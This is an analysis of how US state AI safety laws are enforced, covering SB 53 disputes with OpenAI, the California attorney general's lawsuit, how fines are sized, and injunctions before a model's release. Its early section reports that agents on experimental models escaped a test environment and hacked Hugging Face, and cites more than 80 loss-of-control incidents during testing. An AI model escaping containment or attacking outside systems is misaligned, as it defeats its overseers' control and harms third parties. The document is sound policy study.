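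*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second set of allegations, which the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law. It committed to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

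This looks like an easier case than the one in February, since anyone can check whether a report contains a tier. But OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, which only its internal records would show. If it did, it could have kept its promise to assign them, and the dispute would then be over whether its published risk summaries were good enough.

Meanwhile, SB 53 did not cover a much bigger incident in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under the act, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the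 hack caused neither. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen SB 1047. OpenAI, which disclosed the hack itself, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

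California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

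On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under laws older and more general than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta wants court orders as well as money, and SB 53 would have provided only a fine. The suit is also mainly about how OpenAI tested its models, while much of SB 53 is about what a developer publishes when it releases one. The accusation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" does come close to an SB 53 violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

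As of early December 2026, no suit for an SB 53 penalty is on public record. It is too early to conclude much from this. The act has been in effect for only eleven months, investigations are confidential, and Bonta may still be looking at the Midas Project's claims.

The OpenAI suit shows how much depends on access to evidence. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The company did tell investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It had publicly disclosed 27, so anyone relying on published documents would have known of about a third. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed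 the hack, which is fast for a case like this but slow compared with OpenAI's releases, which included three models between June and early September.

The state is trying to build up its expertise. In late 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). A year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, described SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It concluded that California still needed a stronger system for evaluating models and had to ensure that developers reported enough about serious incidents. Both gaps make it harder for an attorney general to spot a breach before a release. Since the report was finished, one contributor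 has joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI, so the state is recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies it has to check.

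## Setting the size of the fine

Under SB 53, a judge can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation if California's attorney general wins the case. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million against a company that had spent $1 billion on the computing for its model. Most of this gap exists because SB 1047 set the limit as a percentage of the model's training cost, while SB 53 sets it as a fixed sum.

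### Fines as a share of training cost

The 16 April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have let a court fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. The draft excluded labor from that cost but didn't list what counted toward it. Computing and electricity presumably counted. Licensed data, a share of a data center and the company's failed experiments might have too, but the two sides could have disputed each of them.

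The bill that the California Legislature passed in August kept the percentages and narrowed the base to computing power, at the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training. In practice the sum would have looked something like this, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour:

maximum fine = 10% or 30% × chip-hours used in training × average price of a chip-hour

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. That is 400 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 each, the computing cost $1 billion, so the limits were $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. (The fine also required actual or imminent harm.)

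A market price makes the calculation easier to check. Some developers own their chips, and others rent them at a discount from a cloud company that is also their investor, so a developer's accounts may show a price that no outside customer could get.

New York started with lower percentages than California but applied them to a larger base. The New York State Senate's published text of the RAISE bill of 5 March 2025 set the limits at 5% and 15% of the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models. The developer would assess that cost itself, using average US cloud prices at the start of training. New York's limits were half of California's for a developer with one frontier model, the same for one with two equally expensive models, and two and a half times as high for one with five.

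The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from trade associations and think tanks, objected that the bill penalized the resources that drive AI research by tying fines to total compute spending and "personnel headcount". The bill did tie fines to compute spending, but the objection about headcount probably refers to a separate penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers. That penalty was up to $10,000 for each employee who suffered retaliation, regardless of how many people the company employed, and would have gone to that employee.

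### The move to fixed caps

The last version of the New York bill no longer included the percentages. It capped the fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) dates this version, which AGORA archives, to 10 June 2025, two days before the bill passed.

The bill didn't explain these numbers, but they equal 10% and 30% of $100 million, the compute cost above which a newly trained model came under both RAISE and SB 1047. In effect, New York took the fines SB 1047 would have set for the cheapest new model it covered and applied them to every developer.

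Between March and June, the cap on a first fine changed from 5 percent of the total cost of a developer's frontier models to $10 million. This raised the cap for developers that had spent less than $200 million on those models, but for one that had spent $5 billion, it fell from $250 million to $10 million.

The 2026 rewrite then cut both caps by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster noted. The amended act, on the New York State Senate's site, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) discusses these fines under the heading "a penalty structure that satisfies no one." The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets the same caps as New York and also applies them to a missed audit. California's clause, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), has no higher cap for repeat violations. All three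 laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation, so a judge who considers a breach minor can order far less than the maximum.

| Measure | Limit for a first violation | Limit for a later violation | First limit for a developer whose only frontier model cost $1 billion to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | 10% of non-labor development cost | 30% of the same cost | At least $100 million |
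| SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | 10% of the model's training compute cost | 30% of the same cost | $100 million |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 draft | 5% of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models | 15% of the same cost | $50 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (repealed) | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
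| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |

So SB 53's cap comes to 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

The measures also include smaller penalties. New York and Illinois can charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, which adds up to $365,000 over a year. SB 1047 would also have fined operators of large computing clusters and outside auditors, whom the enacted laws do not fine. Those fines were $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a total cap of $10 million for related violations.

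### Why a drafter would scale to compute

A fixed fine that deters a small company may be trivial for a large one. Compute cost is a rough guide to a developer's size, since a company that can spend $1 billion on a training run can usually pay a $100 million fine. Developers also already had to calculate this cost under SB 1047 and the early RAISE bills to see whether the law covered their models.

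A limit set as a percentage of training cost also rises with that cost, without new legislation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. At that rate, a company whose biggest run cost $1 billion would spend about $5.8 billion on one two years later. SB 1047's limit on a first fine would have risen from $100 million to about $580 million, while SB 53's would still be $1 million, worth slightly less after inflation.

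Compute is also roughly linked to danger, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The 10²⁶ threshold relies on the same reasoning, which has the same weakness when used to set fines.

### Problems with compute cost as a base

Under the March 2025 RAISE bill, the fine was based on the compute cost "as reported by the large developer". The developer had to send the attorney general an updated total each year with its audit report. Knowingly understating that total would have been a violation, but the fine for it would have been a percentage of the understated figure. If a developer broke the law before sending its first report, the judge might have had no reported figure to use.

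SB 1047 mostly avoided this. The developer assessed its own costs to decide whether the bill covered a model, but the clause on fines didn't mention that assessment. A judge could presumably have heard expert witnesses and decided the cost. The result would still have depended heavily on the price used. In the example above, the limit on a first fine would have been $80 million at an average price of $2 per chip-hour and $120 million at $3. Prices differ by chip, by length of contract and by month, and the bill didn't say how to average them.

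A drafter also has to decide which computing counts. The June 2025 text of RAISE narrowed compute cost to the "final training run". By then the term only determined which developers the act covered, so the change didn't affect fines. But reusing that definition for a percentage fine would leave out much of what a company spends on computing. If a company spends $300 million on experiments and abandoned runs, $400 million on the run that produces the model, and $300 million on further training that teaches it to use tools and follow instructions, a 10% fine would be $100 million if all of that spending counted, but $40 million if only the $400 million run did. Companies would also have a reason to shift spending to stages that the definition leaves out.

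The enacted laws contain better wording for this, though they use it only to decide which models they cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both California and New York count cumulative compute toward the 10²⁶ threshold, including later fine-tuning. A future bill could apply the same definition to the fine, but it would still need a rule for companies that adapt another company's model. SB 1047 covered some of these companies but didn't make clear whether their fines would be based on the adaptation alone or on the original training as well.

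More fundamentally, training cost doesn't measure the harm a violation causes. If criminals caused the same damage with a model that cost $150 million to train and another company's model that cost $1.5 billion, SB 1047's limits on the fines would be $15 million and $150 million. Training methods also improve, so a later model can match an earlier one's abilities, including dangerous ones, for much less money. Fixed caps don't rise with the harm either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported RAISE, noted that under its $10 million and $30 million caps, the fines wouldn't grow even if an incident cost billions.

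The coalition's worry that a compute-based fine would discourage research seems weaker than these objections. A company that obeys the law pays no fine, however much it spends on training. A company that thinks it has a 5% chance of paying the full 10% fine would expect to pay half a cent for each extra dollar of compute. This is a small disincentive, and the company can reduce it by complying.

### Revenue as an alternative

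The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. American drafters could also tie fines to revenue fairly easily, because the three enacted laws already use revenue to define a large frontier developer.

Revenue has practical advantages over compute cost as a basis for fines. Accountants audit it, tax authorities see it, and nobody has to estimate the price of a chip-hour. It also tracks what a company can afford to pay from its business. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, SB 53's $1 million cap is about 17.5 hours of sales. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, and OpenAI's revenue has presumably grown since.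 Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so $1 million is less than 80 seconds of its sales.

Alphabet also shows a problem with basing fines on revenue. Most of its money comes from advertising, so a 3% fine of $12 billion for a mistake with one AI model would mostly reflect the size of its advertising business. OpenAI, with revenue of $20 billion, would face a limit of $600 million for the same mistake. A revenue-based fine would be close to zero for a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but has hardly sold anything. A fine based on compute would avoid that last problem.

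A drafter could combine the two and cap the fine at a share of compute cost or a share of revenue from AI products, whichever is larger. That would deal with the new laboratory and reduce the distortion from advertising, but companies would then argue about which revenue comes from AI. That would be hard to determine for a company that puts its models into search, email and office software.

### What counts as one violation

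The laws cap fines per violation without defining a violation, so the total depends heavily on how a judge counts. The Midas Project's September allegations against OpenAI, which the company disputes, are an example. The reports for three releases lacked the risk tiers that OpenAI had promised in four categories. If a court found that this broke SB 53, it could count one violation for the overall practice, three for the reports or twelve for the missing tiers.

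| Way of counting | Maximum in California | Maximum for the same conduct under the New York or Illinois figures |
|---|---|---|
| One practice | $1 million | $1 million |
| Three reports | $3 million | $7 million |
| Twelve missing tiers | $12 million | $34 million |

The last column assumes that every violation after the first gets the $3 million cap. A developer would probably argue that "subsequent" means after a court has already found a first violation, so every violation in one lawsuit would get the lower cap. The New York and Illinois laws don't settle this.

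If each day counted as a separate violation, a company that ignored its framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million in California. In New York and Illinois, the fine for missing disclosure statements is $1,000 "for each day", but the main penalty clause does not include those words. A judge could reasonably infer that the legislature chose not to make the main penalty daily. California has no daily fine to compare, but its attorney general would still have to justify treating one continuing failure as 90 violations.

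Fines under SB 1047 would have added up faster. A first violation at 10% of the model's compute cost and three later ones at 30% each would have equaled the entire compute cost. With that much money at stake, lawyers would have worked hard on what counts as a violation, and it's a little surprising that the bill didn't define the term.

A company can also owe fines in several states for one act. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. From 2028, when the Illinois framework duty begins, a developer that breaks its own framework could face a first fine in each of the three states, for a total of $3 million.

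### Whether an early release would still pay

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard way of thinking about fines in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). An offender who cares only about money compares the gain from an offense with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For a company deciding whether to skip a safety step and release a model early, breaking the law pays if

days gained × extra profit per day > chance of a fine × size of the fine

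Suppose the early release brings in $10 million of extra profit a day and the company expects a 50% chance of a fine. A $100 million fine then has an expected cost of $50 million, which offsets five days of early release. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, which offsets 72 minutes.

The next table makes the same calculation for each measure, for a company whose only frontier model cost $1 billion to train.

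| Measure | Early release that a first fine offsets | Early release that a later fine offsets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | 5 days | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 draft | 2.5 days | 7.5 days |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | 72 minutes | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| California SB 53 | 72 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 minutes | 3 hours 36 minutes |

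The $10 million assumption is plausible for the largest companies. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so a new model would have to raise sales by roughly 18% to bring in another $10 million a day. It would have to raise them somewhat more to earn that much in profit after the cost of running the model. Some of the gain may never appear as profit. A company that is losing money may still want to release first to keep customers from moving to a rival, or to impress investors before a funding round.

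The assumed 50% chance of paying the fine is more doubtful, and it makes SB 1047's fine look stronger than it was. Because of the harm condition, a developer that released a model early would usually have paid nothing if nothing went wrong. If the combined chance that the release would cause harm or an imminent threat and that the attorney general would then win was only 5%, the $100 million fine offset 12 hours of early release rather than five days. SB 53's fine applies without harm, so it is more likely for any given violation. But if the chance of paying SB 53's fine was 50%, SB 1047's fine would have had a higher expected cost unless the chance of paying it was 1 in 200 or lower.

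The size of a fine probably also affects the chance that a developer will have to pay it, because an attorney general with a limited staff has to choose cases, and a technical lawsuit with expert witnesses can easily cost the state more than $1 million. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general recover legal fees and costs from the developer. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention them.

Low caps make more sense for duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a transparency report when a large company's staff have already done the tests and written them up. If the report costs $200,000 to prepare and the company expects a 50% chance of a $1 million fine for not publishing it, publishing saves money. Much of what SB 53 requires is similar, so a legislature that mainly wanted disclosure could reasonably have thought $1 million was enough.

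Following a framework can cost far more. If a company has promised a two-week test before each release, keeping the promise costs it $140 million in this example. If the chance of a fine is 50%, the fine would have to exceed $280 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. SB 1047's limit would have been too low for a first violation and barely high enough for a later one. No fixed cap in New York, California or Illinois has come close to $280 million for a single violation.

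Companies don't decide only by this formula. A court ruling that a developer broke its own safety promises would make news, and customers, insurers and government buyers might react more strongly than the size of the fine would suggest. People injured later could use the ruling in a negligence case. Many executives also obey the law because it is the law. These pressures may well deter violations more than a $1 million fine would, but they are strongest at companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are probably not the ones that most need deterring.

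### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Becker's approach also suggests that a fine should equal the harm from the violation divided by the chance of having to pay, when the state catches only some violators. If a violation does $10 million of harm and leads to a fine half the time, the fine should be $20 million.

This fails when the harm is greater than the company's assets, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Raising the legal maximum doesn't help once it exceeds what the company owns. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell treated the problem as a reason for the state to set safety rules in advance. He also gave a reason to rely on liability instead: companies often know more about their risks than regulators do. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 made much the same argument for liability.

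Fining a company for the risky act itself, rather than for the resulting disaster, partly solves the problem. In the earlier example, a $50 billion company's release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the company were certain to pay, a $10 billion fine for the release would be enough. If it had a 50% chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be $20 billion. The company could afford either amount. But at a 10% chance the fine would have to be $100 billion, which is again more than the company could pay.

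No legislature is likely to set fines in the tens of billions for a release that hasn't hurt anyone, and experts can't agree on numbers like the 1 in 100. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so a company would challenge a penalty far out of proportion to its offense. Still, the example gives a sense of scale. On a $1 billion training run, SB 1047's first fine was 1% of the $10 billion of expected harm, and SB 53's is 0.01%.

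### Damages under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general recover monetary damages in addition to the civil penalty. These damages had no cap and would have grown with the harm, so in a catastrophe they would have exceeded the percentage-based fine. If a violation had led to a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property, damages could in principle have reached $2 billion, while the fine for a first violation involving a $1 billion training run was capped at $100 million.

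The April 2024 draft provided for damages to "persons aggrieved", meaning the people who had suffered the loss. The final text dropped those words and didn't say who would get the damages, although it sent the civil penalties to a state fund for law enforcement. A court would have had to decide whose losses the attorney general could claim for and whether the victims would be paid.

The attorney general could also have sought punitive damages under section 3294(a) of California's Civil Code. That section requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, which is a higher standard of proof than civil cases ordinarily require. A developer that made an honest mistake in a safety test would probably not have faced punitive damages, but one that hid a bad result and released the model anyway might well have.

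SB 1047 also had two clauses that made it harder for developers to avoid paying. One voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. The other told courts to look past a company's legal structure if related companies had set it up to limit their liability unreasonably and it would hinder recovery. Without that rule, a group could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt after a disaster. The March 2025 RAISE bill copied both clauses, but the version New York passed in June had neither. The enacted laws count the revenue of affiliated companies when deciding who is a large developer, but their penalty clauses don't make those affiliates pay.

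## Getting an injunction before a model is released

An attorney general needs an injunction to stop a release, because a developer that loses a case over fines or damages can keep the model on sale. Among the state measures, only SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of RAISE allowed injunctions for breaches of the safety duties, and neither is law now. A drafter who wants to restore this power will probably start from the clauses in those two bills, but informed readers disagreed about what SB 1047's clauses allowed.

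### How the clause changed

As introduced by Senator Wiener in February 2024, California's *SB 1047* let a judge grant "preventive relief", meaning a permanent or temporary injunction, a restraining order or another order, including one to delete the model and its weights. The bill's next paragraph allowed other relief, such as damages and a "full shutdown" of the model.

The draft also had a harm condition, but it applied to preventive relief and not to fines, the reverse of the final bill. A judge could grant preventive relief "only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". If a company had skipped its safety tests, the attorney general could have immediately collected a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, but could not have stopped the release without showing imminent danger.

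The condition covered relief "pursuant to this paragraph", but the shutdown order was in a different paragraph. Read literally, the bill required harm or imminent risk for a judge to pause a model for a week, but not to shut it down. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from June, both treated the condition as covering shutdown and damages too, which is presumably what the drafters meant.

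The February text said that the attorney general "shall commence" a case on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. The California Legislature's April amendments kept that condition but made lawsuits optional by changing "shall commence" to "may bring". By July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the clause on relief allowed injunctive or declaratory relief "including, but not limited to" orders to modify the model, shut it down or delete it. The August amendments removed those examples, and the whole clause in the bill that the Legislature passed reads "Injunctive or declaratory relief."

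Calvin described the cut as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. The cut probably didn't rule out the stronger orders, because the July list was only a set of examples and the passed bill also let a judge grant "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A developer would have replied that when legislators delete words, they usually intend to change what the law does.

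A judge would have found a shutdown easier to order than a deletion. SB 1047 required developers to build the capability for a full shutdown before they began training, so the judge would only have had to tell the company to use it. If every copy of a $1 billion model were deleted, a developer that later won at trial could not get it back, so deletion would have made sense mainly as part of a final judgment. There is some precedent for deletion. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete models it had built with its users' photos.

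The June 2025 RAISE text, which AGORA archives, allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" for any violation of the section containing the safety duties. It set no harm condition for either injunctions or fines.

| Text | Orders named | Harm or imminent risk needed for an injunction | Harm or imminent risk needed for the main fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February and April 2024 drafts | Injunction, restraining order, deletion, full shutdown | Yes, though on a literal reading not for a shutdown | No |
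| SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | Injunctive or declaratory relief | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (repealed) | Injunctive or declaratory relief | No | No |

### Whether SB 1047 required the state to wait for harm

Brookings wrote in September 2024 that the attorney general had to wait for critical harm or an imminent threat of it. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) had instead interpreted the amended bill as still letting the attorney general seek an injunction over a breach of any part of it, even if nobody had been harmed. The company considered this much narrower than the pre-harm enforcement in earlier drafts, but "still a vector for overreach".

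The bill's text supports Anthropic's reading. Section 22606(a) lets the attorney general sue "for a violation of this chapter" and lists seven remedies. The harm condition is in the first, the fine based on compute cost. The injunction is the fourth, and neither it nor the section's opening words require harm. The drafting history supports the same reading, because the February and April drafts put a harm condition on injunctions and the passed bill does not. Brookings seems to have read the limit on the fine as a limit on the whole lawsuit.

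Supporters of the bill read it as Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gave two examples of what a court could order before a critical harm: fixing "an egregious vulnerability", or reducing an unreasonable risk before the developer continued to distribute the model commercially. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described most fines as limited to cases of harm or imminent risk, but gave no such limit for injunctions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also concluded that a developer who failed to take reasonable care without causing harm would face only an injunction. This reading is probably right, since both people who wanted the power and a company that worried about it shared it.

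Anthropic didn't say what overreach might look like, but one possibility is an attorney general asking a court to halt a launch over a late document. The clause would have allowed the request because it covered every violation, and only the judge's discretion could have prevented the halt. Anthropic expected the burdens to be manageable if the executive branch was judicious, and it told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

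### Suing before anything has gone wrong

Both bills let the attorney general sue "for a violation", but a developer that is about to release a dangerous model hasn't yet broken the release ban.

A judge could probably still issue an injunction before a violation, since courts regularly forbid acts that a defendant has only threatened. But the developer would argue that other laws authorize this explicitly and RAISE did not. New York's main consumer-protection statute, in the same General Business Law that RAISE amended, lets the attorney general sue someone who "is about to engage in" a deceptive practice. A drafter could easily add similar words, which would remove an argument that could take up the last days before a launch.

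SB 1047 partly avoided the problem, because a company without a proper safety protocol would have violated the bill from the start of training. Under either bill, a developer might also have broken the release ban long before launch by using the model in its own business.

The attorney general would also need evidence that a release was coming, such as an announced date or an internal schedule. No bill required developers to give notice of a release, so the attorney general might get this evidence only days beforehand.

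### What a California judge would ask

The California Supreme Court tells trial judges deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction to consider whether the plaintiff would suffer more from a refusal than the defendant would from the order, and whether the plaintiff has a reasonable probability of winning at trial. A strong showing on one question can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

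A public enforcer can get a head start on the first question. Chief Justice Bird (1983), in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, wrote for a unanimous court about a county that accused a hazardous-waste company of violating a zoning ordinance. The ordinance specifically provided for injunctions. For cases of that kind, the court set out this procedure:

1. The government shows a reasonable probability that it will win at trial.
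2. The judge then presumes that refusing the order would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms to both sides, and takes into account how certain the government's victory looks.

Alexi's *When will a court order an injunction against a governmental entity* quotes a passage explaining that when a legislature bans an activity, it has already decided that the activity is against the public interest, so a judge who finds a probable violation is justified in presuming public harm.

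SB 1047's four-word clause would therefore have lowered the bar for the attorney general to get an injunction. Calvin, reassuring critics, wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be "high but reachable". That is a fair description for an ordinary plaintiff, but the attorney general, suing under a statute that expressly provided for injunctions, could have relied on the presumption instead.

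A developer would try hard to rebut it. Judges don't usually treat lost money as irreparable harm, because the winner can recover it later. But California exempts public bodies from posting the bond that normally covers a defendant's losses from a wrongful injunction, so a developer that lost two months of sales and then won at trial might never get the money back. The developer could also argue that the delay would lose it customers permanently.

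The judge would then have to weigh the developer's losses against the risk to the public, and the two are very hard to compare. If early release earns a company $10 million a day, as assumed earlier for fines, a 60-day delay costs the developer $600 million. If the feared catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the public exceeds that cost once the chance of catastrophe is above 0.06%. If the danger is a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage, the lowest amount that SB 1047 counted as critical harm, the order costs more than it saves even if the attack is certain. Judges don't decide cases by this kind of calculation, and deaths would matter far more than dollars. A delay also achieves little if the model is equally dangerous on day 61, so the state would need to explain what the developer should fix in the meantime.

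The attorney general might find it easier to get an injunction by showing that a developer skipped a required safety procedure than by showing that its model is dangerous. In a case before the California Court of Appeal (2023), a canal company sought to halt a pipeline until a public utility district had done the environmental review that state law required. The trial judge agreed that the district had probably broken the law but refused the injunction because nothing in the record showed how continuing the project would harm the public. The appeal court reversed that order because the judge had not considered harm to the public interest, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. By analogy, releasing an untested model could harm the public interest even if nobody can yet show that the model is dangerous, because the tests are meant to find that out. The analogy is imperfect because environmental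 review informs a decision by public officials, while a model's safety tests inform a decision by a company.

### New York and the federal courts

A private plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in New York normally has to show likely success, irreparable harm and a balance of fairness in its favor. The attorney general has to show less when a statute authorizes the injunction. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), a fraud case against former executives of the insurer AIG, the state's highest court held that the attorney general did not have to show irreparable harm to get a permanent injunction under the state's antifraud statutes. Lower courts have taken a similar approach to preliminary injunctions, requiring the attorney general to show only likely success and a favorable balance of fairness.

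This rule would probably have applied to RAISE because the bill expressly authorized injunctions. But the court in *Greenberg* also considered whether a continuing violation was reasonably likely. That question suits repeated fraud better than a single launch, so a court would have had to adapt it.

The federal test is stricter. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The US Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of fairness favors it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. Lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, which the Supreme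 Court said was not enough.

*Winter*'s requirement that harm be "likely" is a serious obstacle to getting an injunction over a catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of helping to kill thousands of people is extremely dangerous, but it is unlikely to kill anyone. The government could argue that being exposed to such a risk is itself a harm, and a court might agree, though *Winter* offers little support for that argument.

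State lawsuits over SB 1047 or RAISE would mostly have avoided this test, because a state suing under its own law normally stays in state court. A state isn't a "citizen" under the rule that allows disputes between citizens of different states to be moved to federal court. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual four-part test applies even when a federal agency, in that case the National Labor Relations Board, seeks a preliminary injunction that a statute authorizes. Congress can set an easier test only if it does so clearly. If a federal bill simply copied SB 1047's four words, the government would get a weaker power than California would have had.

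### What happens on appeal

A developer that loses will appeal, and the launch may depend on whether the order stays in force during the appeal. In California, a prohibitory injunction, which forbids an act, normally stays in force. A mandatory injunction, which compels an act that changes the existing situation, is normally suspended automatically. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), a trial court had ordered a county board to undo an appointment. The California Supreme Court held that the order was mandatory, so the appeal suspended it.

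An order not to release a model is clearly prohibitory. The model is unreleased when the judge rules and stays that way.

An order to withdraw a released model is harder to classify. The developer would argue that the order compels it to take down a working service that customers depend on. The state would argue that the order only forbids further violations, and could cite *People ex rel. Brown v. iMergent* (2009), in which a California appeal court reasoned that such an order doesn't become mandatory merely because the defendant has to change its usual practice. On that view, an order to stop offering the model would probably survive an appeal, but an order to delete the weights or rebuild the safeguards probably would not. In any case, the state is better off suing before the launch.

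The distinction matters less when the judge first decides whether to grant the order. A later California decision, summarized by the law firm Severson & Werson, applied the *IT Corp.* presumption to mandatory injunctions too, even though courts examine those more closely.

An appeal court can suspend even a prohibitory order before it takes effect. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge granted California a preliminary injunction that barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as contractors. The appeal court suspended the order before it took effect, then upheld it in October. In November voters approved a measure that exempted the companies, so the drivers' status never changed. A frontier model could be out of date by the end of a similar delay.

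A bill can specify that an injunction stays in force during an appeal. SB 53 does this for whistleblowers' injunctions, but neither SB 1047 nor RAISE had a similar rule for safety injunctions. New York has less need for such a rule, because a company's appeal there generally doesn't suspend an injunction unless a court grants a stay.

### Proving that a model is dangerous

Everything above assumes that the attorney general can show probable success. This may be the hardest part of getting an injunction, because almost all the evidence about a model before its release comes from the developer, which chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results.

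If the developer reports that the model gives real help with a biological weapon and that the safeguards fail, the state can use the report against it. More likely, the developer would report some dangerous capability but conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The state would then need its own expert to explain why they aren't, and the expert would need access to an unreleased model. A judge could order the developer to provide access, but the developer would object that this puts trade secrets and security at risk.

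Under either release ban, the state would at least not have had to prove that a catastrophe would happen, only that the risk of one was unreasonable. If the experts agreed that a model had a 1% chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack, the judge would have had to decide whether 1% was too high, not whether an attack was more likely than not. But experts seldom agree on such a probability, and two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

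The judge would also have little time. After a California court grants a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side, it has to hold a hearing on the preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. The judge can appoint a neutral expert, but finding one who understands frontier models and has no ties to the companies could take most of those three weeks.

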